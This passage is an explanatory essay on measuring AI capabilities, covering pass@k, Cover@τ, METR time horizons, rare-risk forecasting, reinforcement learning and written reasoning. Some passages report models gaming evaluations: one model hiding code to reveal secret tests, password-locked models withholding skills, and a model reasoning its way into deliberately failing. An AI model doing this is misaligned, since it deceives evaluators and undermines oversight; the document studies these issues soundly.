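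Evaluators can also correct the score for guessing. If a model either knows the answer or guesses blindly, it knows the answer on (p − g) / (1 − g) of its attempts, where p is its success rate on one attempt and g is the chance that a blind guess is right. A model that is right 10% of the time with 30 possible answers would know the answer on about 7% of its attempts. Evaluators should apply this correction to the success rate on one attempt. With 100 attempts, blind guessing would produce at least one right answer 97% of the time, so the score would barely distinguish knowledge from guessing.

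### Cover@τ

In *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) propose Cover@τ, the share of problems on which a model's success rate per attempt is at least τ. They illustrate it with two models. Model A has a 50% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, while Model B always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 50% | 50% |
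| Pass@10 | 99.9% | 50% |
| Cover@0.2 | 100% | 50% |
| Cover@0.8 | 0% | 50% |

The same ambiguity affects the hypothetical model that got 12% of three-digit multiplications right when asked plainly. If it had a 12% chance on every problem, 25 attempts at each would raise its score to 96%. If it always solved the problems with round numbers and never solved the others, its score would stay at 12%.

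Pass@k turns out to be a weighted average of Cover@τ. For a single problem, the slope of 1 − (1 − p)^k is k(1 − p)^(k−1), and adding up this slope from 0 to p gives back 1 − (1 − p)^k. The problem also counts toward Cover@τ at exactly the thresholds from 0 to p. Averaging over all problems gives

pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) × Cover@τ dτ

With one attempt, every threshold has the same weight. With 100 attempts, thresholds below 5% have 99.4% of the weight, so the score mostly reflects whether the model ever succeeds. A model that leads at every threshold therefore leads on pass@k for every k, but the reverse doesn't hold, since Model A is at least as good as Model B on every pass@k and scores lower on Cover@0.8.

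Dragoi and colleagues used both measures to compare Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with versions trained further by reinforcement learning, on probability problems whose test answers took only 30 different values. With 8,192 attempts, the starting model reached a pass@k of 100%, as a blind guesser would. Its Cover@τ dropped quickly as the threshold rose to 20%. On problems unlike those used in training, the starting model beat the trained ones when it had many attempts, but its lead depended on thresholds below about 1%, and its coverage fell sharply at 2.5%. A blind guesser among 30 answers is right 3.3% of the time, so success at thresholds this low could come from guessing.

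The choice of threshold can also change which training method looks better. Averaged over five kinds of problem, models trained with GRPO and GSPO scored 17.9% and 18.0% on a single attempt. GRPO covered more problems at a threshold of 0.2 (22.7% versus 20.3%), while GSPO covered more at 0.8 (15.4% versus 12.0%).

Cover@τ needs many samples per problem. With only ten samples, a model that solves a problem 70% of the time will appear to meet a threshold of 0.8 in 38% of tests.

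### Finding the right answer among the attempts

Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of the attempts is correct, so it assumes that somebody can recognize the correct answer. Chen and colleagues describe it as the score of the best sample chosen by an oracle that already knows the tests. Their version of Codex with extra training on standalone functions solved 37.7% of problems in one attempt. With 100 attempts, it solved 77.5% if the unit tests determined which sample counted, but 44.5% if they instead took the sample to which the model gave the highest average log-probability per token. Selecting by the model's own probabilities therefore gained only about 7 of the 40 extra percentage points, and the rest depended on the tests.

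Picking one sample out of 100 can add up to 6.6 bits of information about each answer, and picking a separate prompt for each question adds information in the same way. In an extreme case, a thief who tries all 10,000 codes on a four-digit lock will open it without knowing the code, because the lock opens only for the right one.

Whether to count the checker as part of the system depends on whether the user has one. A programmer who already has unit tests can use a model that is right once in 100 attempts, and it's fair to say that the model and the tests together can do the job. A patient who receives 100 different diagnoses, one of them correct, gains little without a way to tell which one it is.

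Checkers also make mistakes, and repeated attempts make it more likely that a wrong answer will be accepted. If a set of tests accepts 1% of wrong programs, a model that never writes a correct one still has a 63% chance of passing at least once in 100 attempts. Some models also exploit weak checkers. METR (2026), an organization that tests AI models, found more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run with the same scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests. The measured ability depended heavily on how METR detected and scored the cheating.

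Majority voting needs no checker. The evaluator samples many answers and takes the one that more than half of the samples agree on. Dragoi and colleagues treat this as equivalent to Cover@0.5, which is exactly true only when the number of samples is very large. Here are the chances for 25 independent attempts:

| Success rate on one attempt | At least one right | Majority right | All 25 right |
|---|---|---|---|
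| 10% | 93% | about 0% | about 0% |
| 40% | over 99.9% | 15% | about 0% |
| 60% | over 99.9% | 85% | about 0% |
| 90% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 7% |
| 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 78% |

Some evaluators take the most common answer even if it has no majority. The correct answer can then win the vote even if the model gives it only 30% of the time, as long as the wrong answers are all different. If the model is right 40% of the time and makes the same mistake the other 60%, more votes make the chosen answer less likely to be correct. Voting also works poorly for programs and essays, because two good ones are rarely identical.

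A correct majority answer is better evidence of a model's ability than one correct answer picked by a checker, because the model's own outputs determine which answer is chosen. But a majority vote can miss a skill that the model uses only occasionally.

### Succeeding every time

A model that makes payments must get every one right. If it succeeds with probability p on each attempt, its chance of k successes in a row is p^k, so a model that is right 90% of the time has a 35% chance of getting ten payments right. To have a 95% chance of getting 1,000 right, it needs a success rate of about 99.995% on each. Averaged over tasks, this chance is a weighted average of Cover@τ, with weights kτ^(k−1), which favor high thresholds more as k grows. On ten attempts in a row, Model B scores 50% and Model A scores 0.1%, although Model A scores higher on pass@10.

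Showing that a model is highly reliable takes many trials. An evaluator who wants 95% confidence that a model succeeds at least 99% of the time on a task needs about 300 successes in a row.

METR reports the length of task a model can finish at two levels of reliability, 50% and 80%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long human experts take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR times people on a set of mostly software tasks and fits an S-shaped curve to the model's success rate as the tasks get longer. The two horizons are the task lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%. They measure how difficult tasks are for people, who usually take several times longer than models.

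GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives its 80% horizon as 25 minutes. If the curve kept its shape, the 99% horizon would be about 30 seconds. METR doesn't report a 99% figure because estimating one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

A 50% horizon could describe a model like A or a model like B. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 was a mixture of the two. METR runs each task six times. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded in all six attempts on about a third, failed in all six on another third, and got mixed results on the rest. A model with a 90% success rate on a task has a 53% chance of succeeding all six times, so GPT-5's true success rate may be below 100% on some of the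 tasks it solved every time.

Horizons have grown quickly since then. Cotra (2026) gives a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the model solved most of the available tasks. METR's enlarged set has 228 tasks, 31 of which take eight hours or more, and METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of those 31. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

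ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, although the rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10%. Equal ratios of time also aren't equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed the 228 tasks with a more flexible curve and found that difficulty for models hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

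Models may be much less reliable in ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used another index of model performance to reconstruct an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September 2026. OpenAI's and Google's data on their internal work gave horizons 133 and 177 times shorter, or roughly 12 and 9 minutes. The exact ratios don't mean much, because the reconstruction extrapolates well beyond the range that METR trusts. Real work also includes requests that nobody could satisfy, and if one request in five is impossible, even a perfect model can't succeed more than 80% of the time. Still, it's plausible that much of the gap comes from work that, unlike METR's tasks, is neither self-contained nor automatically scorable.

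### When one success in a million matters

A model that succeeds at a task once in a million attempts is useless to a programmer. But if a model produces a harmful output at that rate, and people send it a million such requests, there is a 63% chance of at least one harmful output. With ten million requests, it is almost certain. An evaluator who tests a few hundred prompts will usually see none.

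Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate such risks from much smaller tests. They start with each prompt's elicitation probability, which is the chance that a sampled answer to it shows the behavior. If people send n prompts with elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, and the model answers each once, the chance of at least one bad output is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

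This is pass@k with a different probability for each attempt. The total can be high even if no single prompt is likely to work.

Most of the risk often comes from a few prompts that are unusually likely to produce the behavior, and a small test may not include them. Jones and colleagues found that each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, the logarithm of the highest probability shrinks in size by about the same factor. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behavior, and the worst of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. The base-10 logarithm goes from −6 to −4, so its size shrinks by a third. The forecast is then about 0.2% for the worst of 10,000 prompts and about 1.7% for the worst of 100,000.

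In practice, the researchers fit the line to the ten highest probabilities in the test. They tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with a language model writing 100,000 requests for each. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings for the worst prompt, 72% were within a factor of ten. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

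These forecasts assume that people will send the same kinds of prompts after release as in the test, but someone determined to get a dangerous answer will adapt their prompts. Jones and colleagues also checked their forecasts only up to about a thousand times the size of the test, whereas a commercial model may answer billions of requests.

Other researchers estimate the probability for a single prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses activation steering to make an unsafe version of the model that produces harmful answers more often. It samples from that version and weights each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. This can estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 ordinary samples would contain no harmful answer 95% of the time. *Estimating Rare Events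 in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) deals with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, where ordinary sampling is impractical.

The danger of a rare output depends partly on whether someone has to recognize it before it can do harm. If a model that controls a company's servers deletes the backups once in a million tasks, the damage is immediate. But someone who asks 10,000 times how to make a poison and gets one correct recipe has to know which one it is. A trained chemist might, but an amateur probably wouldn't, so the same one-in-10,000 success rate is much more dangerous when a chemist is asking.

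## Whether reinforcement learning adds skills or makes existing ones reliable

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards can turn a model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts into one that solves it nearly every time. To test whether the training added a skill, an evaluator can sample many answers to each problem from the model before and after training. If the original model eventually solves the same problems, the training probably made an existing skill more reliable. If the trained model solves problems that the original model misses in hundreds of attempts, it may have learned a new skill.

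### The base model catches up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning, using problems in mathematics, programming and mathematics with pictures. The main base models were Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. Other researchers had trained a copy of each on mathematics problems, rewarding only correct final answers. Yue and colleagues gave each base model and its trained copy the same prompt, without solved examples, and sampled at a temperature of 0.6. They allowed up to 128 attempts per problem on most benchmarks and 1,024 on two sets of competition problems.

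The models trained with reinforcement learning did better on a single attempt, but the base models did better when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained copy at 128 attempts. The same pattern appeared in programming, where a lucky guess will almost never pass every unit test.

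A model can reach the right answer to a math problem through bad reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the rarest successes. On a set of grade-school problems, the base model solved 25 problems in fewer than 5% of its attempts at each, and at least one attempt contained correct reasoning for 24 of them. For the trained model, the figure was 23 out of 25. On AIME 2024, they removed problems that looked easy to guess and found correct reasoning for five out of six problems with the base model (leaving out one unclear case) and four out of six with the trained model.

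Training also lost some problems. The 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems at least once. Its trained copy solved 19, all of them among the 23. The loss grew with longer training when Yue and colleagues trained the same base model on 2,000 olympiad-style problems:

| Training steps | New olympiad problems, 1 attempt | New olympiad problems, 256 attempts | MATH500, 1 attempt | MATH500, 256 attempts |
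|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

The base model doesn't always solve more problems than the trained model when both get many attempts. On MATH500, the trained model was a point ahead after 150 steps, and all six training methods that Yue and colleagues compared finished slightly ahead of the base model. The base model's lead elsewhere may not mean much, since Dragoi and colleagues found that a similar lead came from problems the base model solved in less than about 1% of attempts. In the table, training more than doubled the score on one attempt, while the share of problems solved at least once in many attempts stayed about the same or slowly fell.

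Yue and colleagues also checked whether the base model could have written the trained model's reasoning. They used perplexity, which is lower when a model gives a text higher probability:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per token)

On two AIME problems, the trained model's answers had perplexities under the base model as low as those of the base model's own most likely answers. Two problems are a small sample, and perplexity is an average over tokens, so it can hide a few decisive ones. For example, if the base model gives five tokens in a 1,000-token answer a probability of 1 in 1,000 each, the answer is 10¹⁵ times less likely than if those five tokens were certain, but its perplexity is only about 3.5% higher.

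Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's written solutions, had a different effect. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model trained on DeepSeek R1's solutions scored well above its base model however many attempts each was allowed. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation can introduce new ways of reasoning, whereas current reinforcement learning stays within what the base model could already do. This makes sense, because a long written solution can show a method, while a pass-or-fail reward gives at most one bit of information.

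### What a model can reach within a budget

In principle, a language model can produce any text, because the softmax function never gives a token a probability of exactly zero. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) therefore defines a model's accessible support as the behaviors it can practically produce within finite budgets for sampling, search and training. Training is elicitation if it makes behaviors in this set more likely, and creation, or teaching, if it adds behaviors to the set.

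They analyze a common form of reinforcement learning that rewards good answers and penalizes the model for moving away from the base model. It looks for new probabilities, q, that maximize

average reward under q − β × KL(q ‖ p₀)

Here p₀ is the base model's probabilities, KL measures how far q is from them, and β sets the size of the penalty. The best solution is

q(answer) = p₀(answer) × exp(reward / β) / Z

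where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. With a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and β = 0.1, the odds of a right answer rise by a factor of about 22,000:

| Base model's success rate | Success rate after reweighting |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99.6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 69% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2% |
| 0 | 0% |

A score can therefore jump from almost zero to almost perfect when training has only reweighted answers the model could already give.

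The formula describes an ideal end point. In practice, a model learns only from the attempts it samples, which will seldom include a one-in-a-million answer. The formula also treats each question separately, although training on one question changes the weights that the model uses for all the others. Yue and colleagues left the penalty out of their main training runs, so the formula does not imply that those models stayed close to the base model.

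Li and Liu distinguish four regimes:

| Regime | Before training | What training has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration-covered elicitation | The behavior is common in ordinary sampling, such as a particular output format | Make it more consistent |
| Tail reweighting | The behavior appears only among many attempts | Find the rare successes and make them more likely |
| Barrier-crossing discovery | Success depends on a series of unlikely steps that ordinary sampling seldom completes | Change how the model produces attempts, for example with search, tools or rewards for useful steps |
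| Unsupported | The behavior has no probability at all | Bring in new information, because there is nothing to copy or reward |

The type of training doesn't determine whether a model gains new skills or becomes more reliable at existing ones. Supervised training on a stronger model's solutions can expand what a model can reach, while reinforcement learning that stays close to the base model may only change the probabilities of solutions it could already reach. Li and Liu offer accessible support as a diagnostic concept, with no single way to measure it, and its boundary depends on the budget. Two evaluators with different budgets could therefore correctly draw different conclusions about whether the same training run taught the model anything.

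### Getting the gain without training

If reinforcement learning only reweights a base model's answers, a better way of sampling from the base model should give a similar gain. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested this with power sampling, which raises the probability of each complete answer to a power α and samples in proportion to the result.

Power sampling differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens the probabilities one token at a time. Suppose one answer begins with A and has a probability of 40%, and three answers begin with B and have 20% each. With α = 2, power sampling squares the probabilities of whole answers, which gives the A answer a 57% chance. The equivalent temperature, 1/2, squares the probabilities of the first tokens, 40% and 60%, and gives the A answer only a 31% chance. Power sampling can therefore favor a less likely first step that leads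 to a likely answer.

Nobody can add up the probabilities of all possible answers, so Karan and Du approximate. Their program drafts some text, picks a random point in it and rewrites everything after that point. It then keeps either the old version or the new one, with odds that depend on how probable each is under the base model. They used α = 4, and the method generated about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. It needs no training and no answer key. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

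| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

On MATH500, power sampling produced 87% of the gain from reinforcement learning, and low temperature alone produced 67%. Neither method uses information about which answers are right, so neither can have taught the model mathematics, and their gains are clear evidence that they elicited skills it already had.

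The theory behind power sampling is less secure. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) found that practical power samplers never get close to the distribution they aim for and mostly keep whichever candidate is most probable. On MATH500, one such sampler raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 39.0% to 70.6%. A much simpler program reached 70.0% by writing 16 answers in parallel and, every 64 tokens, copying the four most probable ones over the rest. When Talwar and colleagues trained the model to match the power distribution more exactly, its answers became far too short, because short texts tend to have higher probabilities. The gain is still elicitation, since choosing the most probable answer doesn't use the answer key either.

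Power sampling does much worse on harder problems. Zhang and colleagues tested a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on AIME problems, and it got 10.0% of the 2024 problems and 9.6% of the 2025 problems right. Power sampling got 9.6% and 13.8%, while a copy trained by reinforcement learning got 23.1% and 22.9%. On MATH500, power sampling recovered only 18% to 27% of the gain from reinforcement learning for three pairs of models. Part of the reason is that Zhang and colleagues used sampling at a temperature of 0.6 as the baseline, which already captures some of the benefit. The limit on answer length may also have lowered the AIME scores, because power sampling raised the share of answers that never reached a conclusion from 12% to 22%.

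This failure doesn't show that reinforcement learning taught the model anything, because a base model's most probable answer to a hard problem may be wrong. Zhang and colleagues had the base model write the answers, but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' top choices differed. This replaced about 4% of the tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain from training. Using the base model's own top choice at those points recovered only about half, so the trained model's choices were better. But with 256 attempts per problem, the base model solved 61.6% of the AIME problems and the trained model 61.4%. Training seems to make the model regularly choose good tokens that the base model already chooses occasionally.

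### Problems the model had never solved

In the experiments so far, the base model solved most of the problems at least occasionally. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, looked for problems that it never solved. They adapted an old computer game in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots by the colored tape each one carries. They invented a small programming language for the game, so no model could have seen the solutions. In one family of puzzles, the factory has to accept every tape that contains a given sequence of colors. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters made 128 attempts at each of 100 test puzzles in this family and failed all 12,800 times, so its average success rate was probably below 1 in 4,000.

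Training that rewarded only fully correct programs achieved nothing, because no attempt earned a reward. Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for each test a program passed, and later switched to the all-or-nothing reward. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of programs were fully correct. Then the success rate rose suddenly to nearly 100%, including on the test puzzles.

By Li and Liu's criterion, this counts as creating a skill for anyone limited to about 128 attempts. The method doesn't always work, though, since the model's score stayed at zero on a harder family of puzzles. Practice on related puzzles could replace partial credit, but only if they were similar enough to the target family. Puzzles about matching color patterns worked, while puzzles of similar difficulty that treated the tape as a number did not.

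Sun and colleagues also tested whether reinforcement learning can combine skills. They trained the same model to write programs that simulate bouncing objects, using separate exercises for features such as gravity or a moving container. On new tasks that combined two features, 60% to 70% of its programs were fully correct, compared with almost none before training. It still failed on tasks that needed a different kind of solution, such as finding starting conditions that make an object repeat its path exactly. Sun and colleagues think skills are easier to combine in programming, because merging two existing pieces of code often requires no new idea.

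Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain why ordinary training does so little for the hardest problems. GRPO, the usual training method, scores each attempt against the other attempts at the same problem:

advantage = (reward − group average) / spread of rewards in the group

If every attempt fails, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Cai and colleagues therefore sampled up to 256 attempts per problem to find ten that the model could barely solve and ten just out of its reach. They fine-tuned the model on a teacher's written solutions to these 20 problems, continued with GRPO, and repeated the cycle three times.

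Across five models and three benchmarks, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by 9.8 points on average. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points on average, but the effect varied widely. It raised Qwen3-8B's share from 12% to 37% on AIME 2025 and lowered a Llama model's from 74% to 55% on MATH500.

Counting each model separately, the base models left 538 problems unsolved and the curriculum-trained models left 350. Of the original 538, 226 became solvable, so the models must also have lost the ability to solve 38 others. Some problems will move in each direction by luck, but that is unlikely to explain such a large imbalance. The teacher's solutions may explain much of it because they gave the models new information. The experiment shows that reinforcement learning combined with a little teaching can extend the range of problems a model can solve, but not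 that reinforcement learning can do so alone.

### Agents that search for information

What an agent finds in one turn can affect what it does in the next. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) therefore limits both the number of attempts, k, and the number of rounds of tool use within each attempt, T. The researchers used 200 questions to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions with a search tool. They trained one version on expert demonstrations and another by reinforcement learning. Some questions needed two independent searches. In others, called bridge questions, the second search depended on the result of the first. For example, the model might have to find a film's director and then the director's nationality.

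This table gives the number of problems out of 100 that each version solved at least once in 64 attempts, with up to five rounds in each:

| Problems | Before training | Demonstrations | Reinforcement learning | Gained and lost by reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, without the tool | 84 | 89 | 84 | 3 gained, 3 lost |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 | 5 gained, 1 lost |
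| Bridge questions | 77 | 73 | 81 | 5 gained, 1 lost |

On bridge questions, the lead from reinforcement learning grew with the number of attempts, the opposite of Yue and colleagues' result in mathematics. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning widens what agents can do on tasks of this kind. But only six bridge questions changed, and they split five to one. If each had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would happen 22% of the time. For both kinds of search question together, where ten were gained and two lost, the figure is about 4%.

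Zhai and colleagues' explanation of the gain also sounds like reweighting. Reinforcement learning made the agent favor whichever of its existing strategies more often led to a right answer, and the improvement came mostly from better use of the information it found. They call this a new capability because the agent solved questions that it had missed in 64 attempts. Li and Liu would ask whether the agent could have solved them without the training in 6,400 attempts.

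### When a model has the parts but never the whole

Much of the disagreement is about how to define a skill. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, and a base model gets each one right 30% of the time, independently of the others. It will produce a complete solution about once in 170,000 attempts, so 256 attempts have about a 0.15% chance of including one. If training raises the success rate on each step to 90%, the model will solve the problem in about 35% of attempts. Whether training has added a new skill or made ten existing ones more reliable depends on whether a skill means solving the whole problem or getting a single step right.

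A model can have all the parts of a skill without having the skill. One that knows every command in a programming language has the parts of every program in that language, but we wouldn't say it can write them all. However, if we count only complete solutions, whether the model has the skill depends on how many attempts the evaluator allows.

An evaluator can test each step separately by supplying the correct earlier steps, as *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* does for tasks with images. If the model succeeds at every step with this help but never completes a solution without it, it lacks the skill of combining the steps. Sun and colleagues' simulations suggest that a model can learn this skill from pass/fail feedback alone when combining the steps requires no new idea.

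A model that never produces a complete solution may instead have the skill but withhold it, like Greenblatt and colleagues' password-locked models. This is implausible for the factory puzzles, because Sun and colleagues invented the puzzles' language. On a familiar task, such as finding security flaws in software, a score that jumps from zero during reinforcement learning could mean that the model learned to combine what it knew, or that it had been withholding the skill.

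## Whether written reasoning counts as part of the ability

Most of the models in the reinforcement learning experiments wrote out their reasoning before answering, both before and after training. The same weights can score much lower if an evaluator forbids this, as in the invented multiplication example. To decide which score reflects the model's ability, we need to know what writing out the reasoning adds.

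### What a written token adds

The text goes through a transformer's layers once for every token the model produces. A layer can do many calculations in parallel, but a calculation that needs the result of another generally has to happen in a later layer. The number of layers therefore limits how many dependent steps a model can complete before it produces its next token, however much it knows.

The model adds each token it writes to the text, then runs through all its layers again with that token as part of the input. A 60-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning can therefore carry out a chain of calculation up to 60,000 layers long. The text also works as a memory, because every later pass can use it.

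Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* builds on an idea from Google DeepMind for measuring how much a model can do between readable outputs. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of calculation that doesn't pass through readable text. In an ordinary transformer, it stays at about one forward pass no matter how much the model writes, because information that bypasses the text can only move from lower layers to higher ones.

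Repeated squaring shows the difference. Start with 12, square it, keep the last two digits, and do the same to the result, eight times in all:

12 → 44 → 36 → 96 → 16 → 56 → 36 → 96 → 16

Suppose a task consists of rounds that each need the result of the one before, and a 40-layer model uses five layers per round. In a single pass, the model can do at most eight rounds, so it has to guess the result of the ninth. If it writes down each result, it can do 900 rounds with the same 40 layers.

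A model could also find a shortcut. From the second round on, the results repeat every four rounds, so the 902nd result is the same as the second, 36. But if each round keeps the remainder after dividing by a huge number whose factors are secret, skipping ahead is much harder, and cryptographers have built puzzles on the assumption that nobody can do it.

Several theorems describe what written steps add in general. Assuming a widely believed conjecture about shallow circuits, Feng and colleagues proved in 2023 that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't directly evaluate arithmetic expressions of every length unless its size grows faster than any polynomial in the expression's length. A transformer of constant size can do it if it writes out the steps.

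Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a model gains very little from written steps if their number grows only with the logarithm of the problem's length. If the number can grow as any polynomial in the length, the model can solve every problem that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time. Li and colleagues showed in 2024 that T written steps are enough to imitate any circuit with T logic gates, roughly by writing down the output of one gate at a time. In their experiments, written steps greatly improved the accuracy of shallow transformers on serial tasks, including repeated squaring.

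These theorems are about what some choice of weights could do, and training may not find those weights. They also concern problems whose size grows without limit, so an evaluator can't use them to find the size at which a particular model has too few layers. They don't explain every failure either. Frontier models in mid-2026 still couldn't multiply five-digit numbers without written working, although the theorems don't rule out multiplication in a single pass. That limit seems to come from what the models had learned.

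### More time or a different skill

One view is that letting a model write out its reasoning only gives it more time and somewhere to write. Harding and Sharadin count how long Kevin gets to look at each vase among the background conditions of his test, so on their account giving him more time doesn't change his ability. Written reasoning also can't teach the model the answer as a worked hint might, because the model writes all of it and the evaluator adds no information about the problem.

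But extra time can change which skill a test measures. Someone who needs ten minutes and a pencil to multiply two numbers may be bad at mental arithmetic, which people practise separately. So it's also reasonable to treat solving a problem in one pass and solving it with reasoning as two abilities. The two scores predict performance in different uses. A company that uses a model to complete a programmer's code as she types can't wait for 5,000 tokens of reasoning, so it learns little from the score with reasoning.

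If solving a problem with written reasoning and solving it without are two abilities, there is no obvious reason to stop at two. Solving it with 100 tokens of reasoning could be one ability and solving it with 10,000 another. Even "no reasoning" covers different conditions, because an answer can take many tokens. A model that replies with a 500-token program runs 500 forward passes, and later lines can use decisions recorded in earlier ones. The order in which the model writes the answer can also matter. The last digit of a sum depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, while the first digit may depend on every carry, so the sum is easier for a model that writes the digits from last to first.

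I think most of this disagreement disappears once the task description includes the time limit. "Multiplies three-digit numbers" and "multiplies three-digit numbers without writing anything first" are different tasks, as chess and blitz chess are. On Harding and Sharadin's analysis, a model that succeeds only with written reasoning can do the first, because some set of conditions makes it reliable, but not the second, because the permitted conditions exclude writing. If a company switches reasoning off to get faster replies, the model lacks the ability only in that deployment, as it would behind a filter.

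Harding and Sharadin hold that written reasoning affects whether a model succeeds, not what it attempts. This fits repeated squaring, where the model has the same goal with or without the writing. It fits less well when the model has to decide whether to do the task. In Chaudhary's experiment with warnings about unlearning, the model used its written reasoning to decide to fail. A model may also notice halfway through its working that it has misread the question. An evaluator who sees a score rise with reasoning therefore has to check whether the model was attempting the same task with and without it.

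### A hint or a solution outline

Some prompts ask for reasoning without saying anything about the problem. In 2022, Kojima and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to arithmetic word problems, and a version of GPT-3 went from 17.7% correct to 78.7%. Starting the answer with the word "First," worked almost as well, at 77.3%. Extra words alone didn't help, since adding "It's a beautiful day" left the model at 13.1%. The step-by-step prompt was the same for every problem and didn't explain how to solve any of them, so the model already had the method and the prompt got it to use it.

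A solution outline is different because it gives the model the steps. Suppose the question is when a train arrives if it leaves at 9:40 and travels 150 kilometers at 60 kilometers an hour. An evaluator might add instructions to divide the distance by the speed, convert the result to hours and minutes, and add that to the departure time. A model that then answers 12:10 has shown that it can carry out the three steps, but not that it can choose them, which is much of the skill in solving a word problem.

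How much of the solution comes from the model depends partly on who wrote the outline. If the same model writes an outline in one call and follows it in the next, the evaluator has only split the model's reasoning between two calls. If the evaluator writes an outline for each problem, some of the solution comes from the evaluator. The evaluator also contributes, less visibly, by reading ten of the model's outlines and giving the model the best one, because choosing among ten adds up to 3.3 bits of information per problem.

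An evaluator can check what an outline contributes by giving the model one written for a different kind of problem. If the score rises as much as it does with the matching outline, the outline was probably only getting the model to work in steps. If only the matching outline helps, the model needed its content, and the score reflects both the model and the outline.

### What models solve without writing anything

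Written reasoning helps mostly with mathematics and logic, according to a 2024 study by Sprague and colleagues, who combined results from more than 100 papers and ran their own tests with 14 models on 20 datasets. On MMLU, models did almost as well answering directly, unless the question or the answer contained an equals sign. This roughly fits the theory, since recalling a fact takes few dependent steps and algebra takes many. But the study mostly covered models that reasoned because a prompt told them to, before developers began training models to reason at length.

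Ryan Greenblatt, who was lead author on the password-locking experiments, later measured how much newer models can do without written reasoning. He put ten solved examples in the prompt and made the model's reply begin with "Answer:", so that the model had to answer at once. The test had 907 fairly easy competition problems, most of them from American middle-school contests.

He chose obscure problems because Claude Opus 4.5, without reasoning, had got 80% to 90% of some better-known ones right and done as well on the hard ones as on the easy ones. A model that works out its answers should do worse on harder problems, so it had probably memorized many of those answers. On the obscure problems, its accuracy fell smoothly as estimated difficulty rose.

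Greenblatt then added text that says nothing about the problem, which researchers call filler tokens. These are the results for Opus 4.5:

| What the model got before answering | Correct |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 45% |
| The numbers from 1 to 300 | 51% |
| Repeated dots | 50% |
| 300 words of dummy Latin text | 51% |
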